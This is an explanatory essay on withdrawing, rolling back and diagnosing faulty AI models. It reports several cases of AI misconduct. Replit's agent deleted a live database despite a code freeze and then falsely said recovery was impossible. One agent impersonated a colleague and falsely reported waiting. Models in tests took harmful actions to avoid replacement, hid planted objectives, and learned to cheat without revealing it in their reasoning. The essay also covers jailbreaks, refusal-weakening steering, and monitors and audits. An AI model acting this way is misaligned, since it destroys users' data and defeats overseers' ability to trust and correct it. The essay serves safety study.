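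Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use it. Lutnick's letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also gave access to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the main worry was who might use the model, since it went to a short list of known organisations while anyone could sign up for Fable. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, and Anthropic promised to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

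The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reported no change to Fable's weights, so the repair seems to have been entirely in the software around the model.

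Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key to the reversal was reassuring officials about bad actors' ability to get around the safeguards. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Lutnick did not publish the standard Fable had met.

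Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's comparisons hold, Amazon's discovery would score low on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It might score higher on ease of use, because the request was simple. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about these measures instead of whether the finding was a "real" jailbreak, though the scores would not have settled whether to withdraw Fable.

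### Why both services could be restored

OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o, which had been serving the same users a few days before. Fable 5 was three days old and had no earlier version to return to, but Anthropic didn't need one because it had cut off access without changing the model. Once the order was lifted, it could switch the same model back on behind a new classifier. If it had destroyed the weights, it would have had to train the model again, with no guarantee that the new model would behave the same way.

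The two withdrawals differed more in their effect on users. ChatGPT users kept their service under the same name during the rollback and had to do nothing, whereas Fable's users had to choose another model. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice because Fable already passed blocked requests to it. It was probably adequate for much everyday work, but it was a poorer substitute for anyone who had chosen Fable for tasks that Opus could not do.

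The suspension took a defensive tool away from the Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. The Members of Congress wrote that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on frontier models for work that included finding and repairing vulnerabilities. A government that withdraws a model to prevent cyberattacks therefore has to weigh the attacks it may stop against the repairs it delays. The models had been on the market for only three days, which limited the disruption because few organisations can have rebuilt their work around them in that time. The same order would have done more damage if it had applied to a model that had been in service for a year.

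Some people depend on a model's manner as much as on its abilities, so a more capable model may not replace it for them. After its rollback, OpenAI concluded that it had to treat personality changes with more care because so many people relied on one system for personal guidance. This dependence also makes it harder to retire a model that has nothing wrong with it.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

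Developers routinely retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears, and researchers can still learn from old models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. The reason Anthropic called most speculative was that models might have morally relevant preferences about their retirement.

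Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and keep the transcript with the weights, though it did not promise to act on the answers. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more help for users who had become attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page on moving from one model to another.

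Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. On February 25, it announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its chat service could keep using the model and that developers could apply for access. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of the model. It made no such promise for other models, because each model kept in service adds to the cost.

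The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the original commitment as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but thought much more was needed to give people practical access to old models. Storing the weights lets the developer bring a model back later, if it can still run them, but doesn't help users who need the model today. The commitment does not mention keeping the software, system prompts and classifiers used with each model, and without these a restored model may behave differently than it did before.

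Preserved weights are also useful after a failure. A developer that keeps the faulty version can compare its answers with the previous version's and check whether a new test would have caught the problem. Anthropic's promise covers every model the company releases, so it should include one withdrawn because of a fault.

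## Undoing what an agent has done: the Replit database deletion

OpenAI could fix GPT-4o for future users by replacing it with an older model. But replacing the model behind an agent doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made to files, records and payments. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it.

### Eleven warnings in capital letters

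Replit is a company whose software builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin was using its agent to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he heads for people in the business-software industry. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, nine days into the work the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

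Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them. These instructions were only text in the model's context, and nothing in the harness stopped the agent from sending a destructive command to the database. SaaStr concluded that a user could not enforce a freeze on Replit.

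The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. After some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran the commands that destroyed the data. When Lemkin asked why, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Those replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible confession based on the conversation, whatever computation led it to run the commands.

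### The rollback that was supposedly impossible

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 18 he posted a correction, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. He got the data back in both accounts, but they differ on how much Replit's rollback contributed.

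He could have found the answer in Replit's quick-start guide. According to a passage quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback reverts database changes along with everything else in the development environment. The live data was in the development database, which had exposed it to the agent but probably also meant that a rollback would cover it.

SaaStr described the false report as deception, but also noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent may have guessed. Lemkin thought it had either made up the answer or not known what recovery options existed. The danger to him was the same in both cases, because a user who believes such a report may start rebuilding the data by hand or let the backups expire.

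An operator therefore needs evidence about the damage that does not come from the agent. The platform's interface lists the available backups, and the database may keep a log of executed commands. The operator can also restore a backup into a separate copy and compare the number of records, so that a bad backup does not affect the live system. The operator needs the same checks when the agent reports that everything is restored, since that report can be just as wrong.

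An agent's own log often contains evidence of its error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the log before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

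In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final report that no agent had written. That count came from a simple text search, so it is more certain than the percentages, which rely on a language model's reading and classification.

### Separating the databases

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve its rollback, let the agent read the documentation on recovery, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent but it could not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported soon afterwards that the separation was available in a test version.

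Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works whatever the agent outputs. Access to the documentation makes a correct report more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The planning mode protects the app while the user stays in that mode, but SaaStr doubted that it was a real code freeze.

According to *Production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Its work can still affect live data indirectly. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies the structural changes made in development to the production database, so a column removed in development is deleted from production along with its data. Replit therefore flags changes that could delete data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy of the production environment, and waits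 for approval. If a user deletes an entire production database by mistake, Replit can recover it for seven days.

### Four kinds of action

Deleting a database is irreversible if it held the only copy of the data, but Lemkin's database could be restored because a saved version existed. Zhai and colleagues classify an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
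|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | A second action restores the exact earlier state | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact reversal, but another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | A correction, a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of data | Nobody can fully undo it |

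"Idempotent" usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also fits that definition, so the defining feature of the first class is that its actions change nothing.

The drawbacks in the last column come from the tools and services, so better planning by the model does not reduce them. An operator can reduce them by changing the tools, for instance so that they make a copy before every deletion or put off irreversible steps until the end of a task.

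Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes. They use it to estimate how many actions outside those classes to expect in a run, but this works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with nineteen harmless tools and one for making payments has a ratio of 0.95, but most of its calls in a run might still be payments. Counting the calls to each tool would give a better estimate of the risk.

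Their rule for choosing how far to roll back is more useful. When a user changes the instructions mid-task, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to the point just before it. Going back further would discard good work, and stopping later would leave the conflicting action in place. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the rule scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of the result, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and restarting. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart. Because the tools were simulated, the test provides little evidence about what happens when a real airline or bank refuses to cancel.

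### How a rollback can pay twice

In a hypothetical case, an agent handles a supplier's invoice for €400. It reads the invoice, edits a file of open orders, pays the supplier and emails a confirmation. The operator then notices that the edit has scrambled the file, and rolls the agent back to a checkpoint from just before the edit.

- Reading the invoice changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
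- The file returns exactly to its earlier state.
- The money stays with the supplier. The operator may be able to cancel the payment before the bank settles it. Afterwards, Zhai and colleagues would class it as irreversible, though the supplier might agree to a refund.
- The email stays in the supplier's inbox. The operator can send a correction, but the supplier may already have read the first message and acted on it.

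The payment and the email were both correct, so the operator would do best to leave them alone. But the restored conversation predates both. When the agent resumes, it finds an open invoice and no sign of a payment, so it pays again. The supplier now has €800 and two confirmations. Wang and colleagues note that agents restored by current checkpointing systems can repeat payments and other completed actions.

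A unique request identifier prevents the second payment:

1. Before the first payment, the harness creates an identifier, such as "invoice-1047-payment", and stores it where a rollback won't erase it.
2. It sends the identifier to the bank along with the payment request. The bank makes the payment and saves the identifier with the result.
3. After the rollback, the agent asks for the payment again, and the harness attaches the same identifier.
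4. The bank recognises it and returns the saved result without moving any money.

This works only if the bank checks identifiers and the harness sends the same one. If the harness generates a new random identifier after the rollback, the bank will pay again. Ordinary software can calculate the identifier from the text of the request because it repeats the request word for word. But as Wang and colleagues point out, an agent's model rewrites the request each time, and "€400 to Acme Ltd" and "400.00 euros to Acme" would produce different identifiers. Basing the identifier on the invoice number is safer.

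An identifier based on the invoice can also block a payment that should go through. If the agent first paid €40 by mistake, a request for the missing €360 under the old identifier would fail or return the old result. The second payment needs its own identifier, preferably issued after a person has checked what the supplier has received.

### What agent checkpoints leave out

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 checkpointing systems for agents by what they mainly restore. It cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action, so these systems probably get regular use.

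| Main target | Systems | Restored | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent framework | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework | Conversation, memory, progress through the task | Project files, running programs, external services |
| The workspace | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code | Project files, in some systems with conversation history | Running programs, files elsewhere, external services |
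| The whole machine | E2B, CRAB, DeltaBox | Files, memory, running programs | External services |

None of the 12 has a general way to restore external services. A rollback also does not remove messages the agent has posted in systems it shares with other agents.

Systems in the same group also differ in how they recover from a failure. LangGraph saves its state after every round of steps, and when it resumes from an earlier point it reruns all later steps, including tool calls, which can cause an invoice to be paid twice. CrewAI by default saves after each completed task and does not repeat tasks recorded as complete, but a payment made halfway through a task could still be repeated. If the user has switched checkpoints on, Hermes automatically saves files before changing them, but by default it skips files larger than 10 megabytes and keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. E2B can restore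 running programs, but only from snapshots the application requested.

Restoring only part of a system's state can produce a combination that never existed before. Cline lets the user restore the project files, the task history or both. If the user restores only the files, the history may still contain a passing test result for code that is no longer there, and the agent may then publish the older, untested code. Wu and colleagues tested five of the systems on 347 recorded tasks each and found that such recovery failures were common in all three groups. They also showed that attackers can exploit the mismatch between what a rollback restores and what it doesn't.

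### Restoring files and a remote database together

Guo and colleagues built Planarian to restore local and remote state to the same moment. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the local machine, and sends its requests to remote services through a proxy, a program that passes them on and keeps a record. A snapshot has five steps:

1. Planarian waits for commands and requests in progress to finish, and holds back new ones.
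2. It freezes the programs running in the sandbox.
3. It saves the parts of their memory that have changed since the last snapshot, and takes a snapshot of the file system. The file system writes later changes to new places on the disk, so Planarian does not have to copy unchanged files.
4. It notes how far the proxy's record of remote requests has got.
5. If every part has succeeded, it marks the snapshot as valid and lets the programs continue.

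Most of this can happen while the model is generating its next output, so the agent loses little time.

Planarian cannot take a snapshot of a remote database that belongs to somebody else, so the proxy prepares to undo each change as the agent makes it. Before the database runs a command, the proxy saves the rows the command will affect, and afterwards it records which rows the command touched. All three steps form one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent raises a price from €10 to €12, the proxy has saved the €10 and can write it back. If the agent adds a row, the proxy has recorded the new row's key and can delete it. The proxy rejects any request it cannot undo.

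To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox and undoes the database changes, starting with the latest. Suppose the agent raises the price from €10 to €12 and then to €15. The proxy has saved the earlier values, €10 and €12. Undoing the latest change first sets the price to €12 and then to the original €10. The opposite order would leave it at €12. Planarian then restores the files, restarts the programs from their saved memory, and describes to the model the restored state and what earlier attempts from that point led to.

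In the classification by Zhai and colleagues, the proxy makes a database change reversible by saving the old values first. This works only while nobody else is changing the same data. If another user sets the price to €20 after the agent's change, the rollback overwrites it with the old price of €10. Planarian assumes that other users cannot touch the data the agent works on. It also has compensating actions only for databases that use the standard query language SQL, so it would not have recovered the €400.

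To measure how much Planarian slows an agent down, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's tool calls and replayed them with and without it. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a Planarian snapshot after every call added 1 per cent to the running time, while standard snapshots, which save everything each time, added 20 per cent. On 16 tasks of building and configuring software, Planarian added under 3 per cent and standard snapshots added 59 per cent. On 50 tasks with a remote database, where Planarian also had to prepare and carry out the compensating actions, it added 3 per cent. Replaying the same calls allows a fair comparison of speed, but it doesn't measure how often a rollback would rescue a failing task.

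Their experiments with games come closer to that. An agent that could use snapshots to return to earlier points in a Mario game scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as an agent without them. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. Rollback accounted for only part of the gain, since an agent that took snapshots but never used them also beat the one without, possibly because the snapshots altered the timing of the game.

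### Remembering the failed attempt

A perfectly restored agent may repeat its mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

*AgentRewind* addresses this by carrying a record of the failed attempt back to the checkpoint. The system saves the conversation and the workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it receives a list of the checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one. It chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on the attempt it is abandoning, covering points such as which ideas proved wrong and what to try instead. The system then restores the files and the conversation, and adds this note along with those from any earlier attempts. It restores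 the conversation from its log without rerunning the old commands, so it does not repeat any payment made before the checkpoint, but the agent could still repeat a payment made after it.

The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task had between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended when it failed the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, agents that carried on from their current state completed 62.2 per cent of the tasks, and agents with AgentRewind completed 87.8 per cent. AgentRewind also did better than starting from scratch with notes on earlier attempts, and better than having a second model review each action for safety. With two other harnesses, it improved on carrying on by 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points.

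One task shows why restarting did worse. An agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files, six of which had been deliberately damaged for use in tests. It ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, and the program "repaired" the damaged files by overwriting them. The agent that carried on created new damaged files, but they did not match the originals. The agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its finished repairs to the library, and it failed all 26 of its further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs, and used the right setting the second time.

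The complete system had a success rate of 87.8 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for never rewinding. Success fell to 43.9 per cent when the system restored the conversation but not the files, and to 51.2 per cent when it restored both but kept no note of the failure. When it restored the files but not the conversation, success was 65.9 per cent, slightly higher than for never rewinding.

The researchers designed the main benchmark themselves, and its feedback helped agents notice that they were stuck. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an independent set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. Outside a benchmark there may be no program that reports a failed requirement, and an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake won't ask to go back to an earlier state.

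*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate language-model reviewer examines the run at intervals and whenever the agent asks. The agent can request a rollback, but the reviewer decides. If the reviewer chooses to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint without the cause of the failure. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

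Yu and colleagues are also stricter about what the notes may contain. Their system keeps general facts about the environment, such as "The archive folder is read-only", which can still be true after a rollback. It stores past progress, such as "I have finished the report", as history that the agent has to check again before relying on it, because the rollback may have removed the report. In the invoice example, the note should give the payment request's identifier so that the agent can ask the bank what happened before it pays anyone.

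## Inspecting a faulty model: audits, monitors and interventions on its activity

When an agent's mistake comes from its model's weights, restoring the files and the conversation doesn't remove the cause, so somebody has to find out what is wrong with the model. Asking the model questions or reading its activations doesn't change it. Altering its activations while it runs can produce behaviour that it would never show in normal use. The most lasting harm comes from training, because a model rewarded for doing well on a diagnostic may learn to pass it while keeping the fault.

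### Audits of models with planted faults

Audits of real models are hard to score because nobody knows for certain which faults a model has. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran such an exercise with four teams of people. It had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, and to conceal that it did so. For instance, if a reward model gave higher scores to answers with lists, a model with this objective would add a list whether or not the user needed one. Three of the four teams identified the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

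The result shows that auditors can find a fault that a model conceals, but four teams are a small sample, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. AI auditors can repeat it, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 faults, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They trained four versions of a model for each fault, 56 models in all. Half learned the fault from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. The models often admitted the fault when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. After that, the models admitted it much less often but still showed the faulty behaviour.

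The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the fault, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
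| Chat, plus many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the model did not choose | 51.6% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They worked because an auxiliary model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it found the fault with the same techniques in only 34.5 to 35 per cent of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never used it.

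One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. From this, the agent worked out what to test, and it found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Tools that read activations helped with some models. On one model that was selectively critical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features and helped the agent find features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the prompting tools. On the models trained more strongly against making admissions, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse on average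 with tools that used activations than with chat alone.

Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its fault and how to hide it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, especially as the agent had ten guesses in each run. A more capable auditor would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the activations.

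### Monitoring activations while a model works

A monitor covers the model's actual work, including situations that auditors did not try. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, which begins with classifiers that read the model's activations at every token it produces.

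In the simplest activation classifier, a program multiplies each activation by a number learned from examples of good and bad behaviour, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. This takes little extra computing, because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI did not specify the design of its classifiers. Their flags go to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning text and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

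A lightweight classifier needs a more intensive check of the sessions it flags. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are dangerous, and the classifier flags nine of those along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Of its roughly 1,009 flags, about 1,000 are false alarms. Stopping every flagged session would interrupt a lot of good work, but investigators can examine 1,009 sessions with much less effort than 100,000. They would still miss the dangerous session that the classifier didn't flag.

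OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule favours stopping when the teams are unsure, but an agent could still keep acting for an hour if both steps took the full time, so monitoring can't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

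OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running them, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The company requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. On August 7, when it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Its previous monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools.

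A monitor of this kind is read-only, so its errors can't damage the model. But false alarms cost money and interrupt work, and when the monitor misses something, real harm goes unnoticed.

### Changing activations to find a cause

Reading activations can show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

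In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, save some of the activations from one run and substitute them into the other. Suppose an assistant deletes old files after one request and archives them after another. If copying activations from the archiving run into the deleting run makes the assistant archive the files there too, those activations probably carry the information that determines whether it deletes or archives. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. The vector might be the average difference between the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it answers dishonestly.

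Conclusions from experiments that alter a model's activations are most reliable when the altered activations resemble those the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common methods and found that all three moved activations away from their natural range. The altered activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

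Patching can put a model in a state it never enters on its own, even when every number comes from a real run. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. One natural run produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first number from the first run into the second, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it lies √2, or about 1.41, from the centre.

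Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how such a state can mislead. The network assigns an input to class A if the combined output of three units is above zero. The researchers added the average difference between the class A and class B activations to the two class B examples.

| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
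| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural Bs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both altered examples as A, but it does so for the first only because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural example. An engineer who concluded from this experiment that unit 3 was responsible for A, and repaired it, would leave the network's normal behaviour unchanged.

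Altering a model's activations can also have a second effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a number representing the context. With the altered activations, the network still output A when that number was below 0.75, but output C when it was above. Without the alteration, it would not have output C at any value below 1. A researcher who tested the change only at 0.5 would miss this effect, and nobody can test a large model in every possible context.

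Both failures occurred in networks the researchers built to demonstrate them. In real models, they showed only that the altered activations leave their natural range, and they stress that this doesn't make a finding wrong. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. In a language model with 7 billion weights, adding a training target to one of the methods kept the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the method less accurate. This lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

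### How steering weakens refusals

Some side effects of steering show up in behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested whether it makes models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. At a chosen layer they changed the activations for each token according to

new activations = old activations + α × *v*

where *v* is a steering vector of length 1 and α sets its strength. They set α between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of the activations at that layer, so the addition was often larger than what the model itself had computed.

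The study tested models from several families with 100 harmful requests from ten categories and 1,000 random steering vectors. A separate language model classed each answer as safe or unsafe. It counted incoherent answers as safe, so a model did not fail merely by producing gibberish.

The published version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that adding random vectors to a model's activations raised the rate of harmful compliance from zero to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model. Random vectors have no meaning, so a well-protected model should keep refusing harmful requests when one is added. The first preprint put the top of the range at 27 per cent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Vectors representing harmless concepts raised harmful compliance about as much as random ones.

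Korznikov and colleagues also tested a public steering service at its default settings, which may reflect normal practice better than very strong steering does. They used a feature for "brand identity", which a company might reasonably use to adjust its writing style. A Llama model with 8 billion weights then answered two harmful requests it should have refused, opening one answer with a disclaimer and presenting the other as fiction. Two requests can't establish how often this happens, but they show that it can happen without an extreme setting.

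*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a later audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, found a larger effect in one case. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its rate of harmful answers from 4 to 42 per cent.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) offers an explanation. A model's first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses, because an answer that begins "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal. Steering vectors made from harmless data, for example to make a model follow a file format, made such openings less likely. They also moved the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones. After either change, it takes less to make the model comply with a harmful request.

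The damage may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that it comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to the intended effect. The researchers remove that part while preserving the effect and limiting how often the model refuses harmless requests. If this works widely, it answers the objection about refusals. It might not prevent side effects that nobody has thought to measure, because researchers must specify which behaviour to protect.

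### A safe copy can still give a wrong diagnosis

When a developer uses steering to look for a fault, most of this harm ends once the steering stops. If the developer works on an isolated copy with no users or live tools, nobody receives the harmful answers. These limits on the harm don't apply when the steering is part of a product.

Isolation protects people and systems from the altered model, but the diagnosis can still be wrong. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, one tool showed the auditing agent each answer twice, once as the model normally gave it and once with steering towards honesty. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5 per cent with ordinary chat to 22.3 per cent with this tool, even though such steering should help with models that conceal their faults. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

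Steering sometimes helped. Another vector, made from answers whose opening words had prompted a confession, was among the better activation tools on the models that were easiest to audit, where it beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 faults. A developer can use such a tool to identify possible faults and then check for them in the unaltered model. If steering produces a confession about inventing citations, the developer can ask the unaltered model for citations and look them up.

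Skipping that check can make a temporary error last. A developer who believes a false confession may retrain the model or edit its weights to remove a fault it never had, and weight edits can themselves do permanent damage.

### When training spoils the diagnostic

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives developers a diagnostic that anyone can read. A model may write that it plans to make a test pass without solving the problem, even though its finished code looks sound. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and final answers. Such monitoring matters more as training continues. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that agents discovered more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as researchers scaled up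 reinforcement learning.

Penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating can train it to cheat without writing down the plan. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses half a point if its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. Honest attempts pass 60 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.6 points on average. Cheating always passes, so it earns 0.5 points if the model writes down the plan and 1 point if it doesn't. The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest attempts, but RL strengthens whatever earns most, which is cheating without writing down the plan. The developer can then no longer detect the cheating by reading the model's reasoning.

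OpenAI observed this in its 2025 experiments. In a passage quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, it reported that training directly on the reasoning text did not eliminate all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent". It advised developers not to put strong training pressure on that text. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result. They trained their models to stop admitting to faults, and the faults remained.

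In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had partly broken its own rule by accident. During RL, language models called graders scored a model's attempts at tasks, and the scores fed into its reward. In some runs, the graders could also see the model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. OpenAI found the error after building a program to detect such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026).

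OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage, for two main reasons. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability, a measure of how well their reasoning reveals what they are doing, stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The measure comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, who had warned that this property might be fragile under different kinds of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

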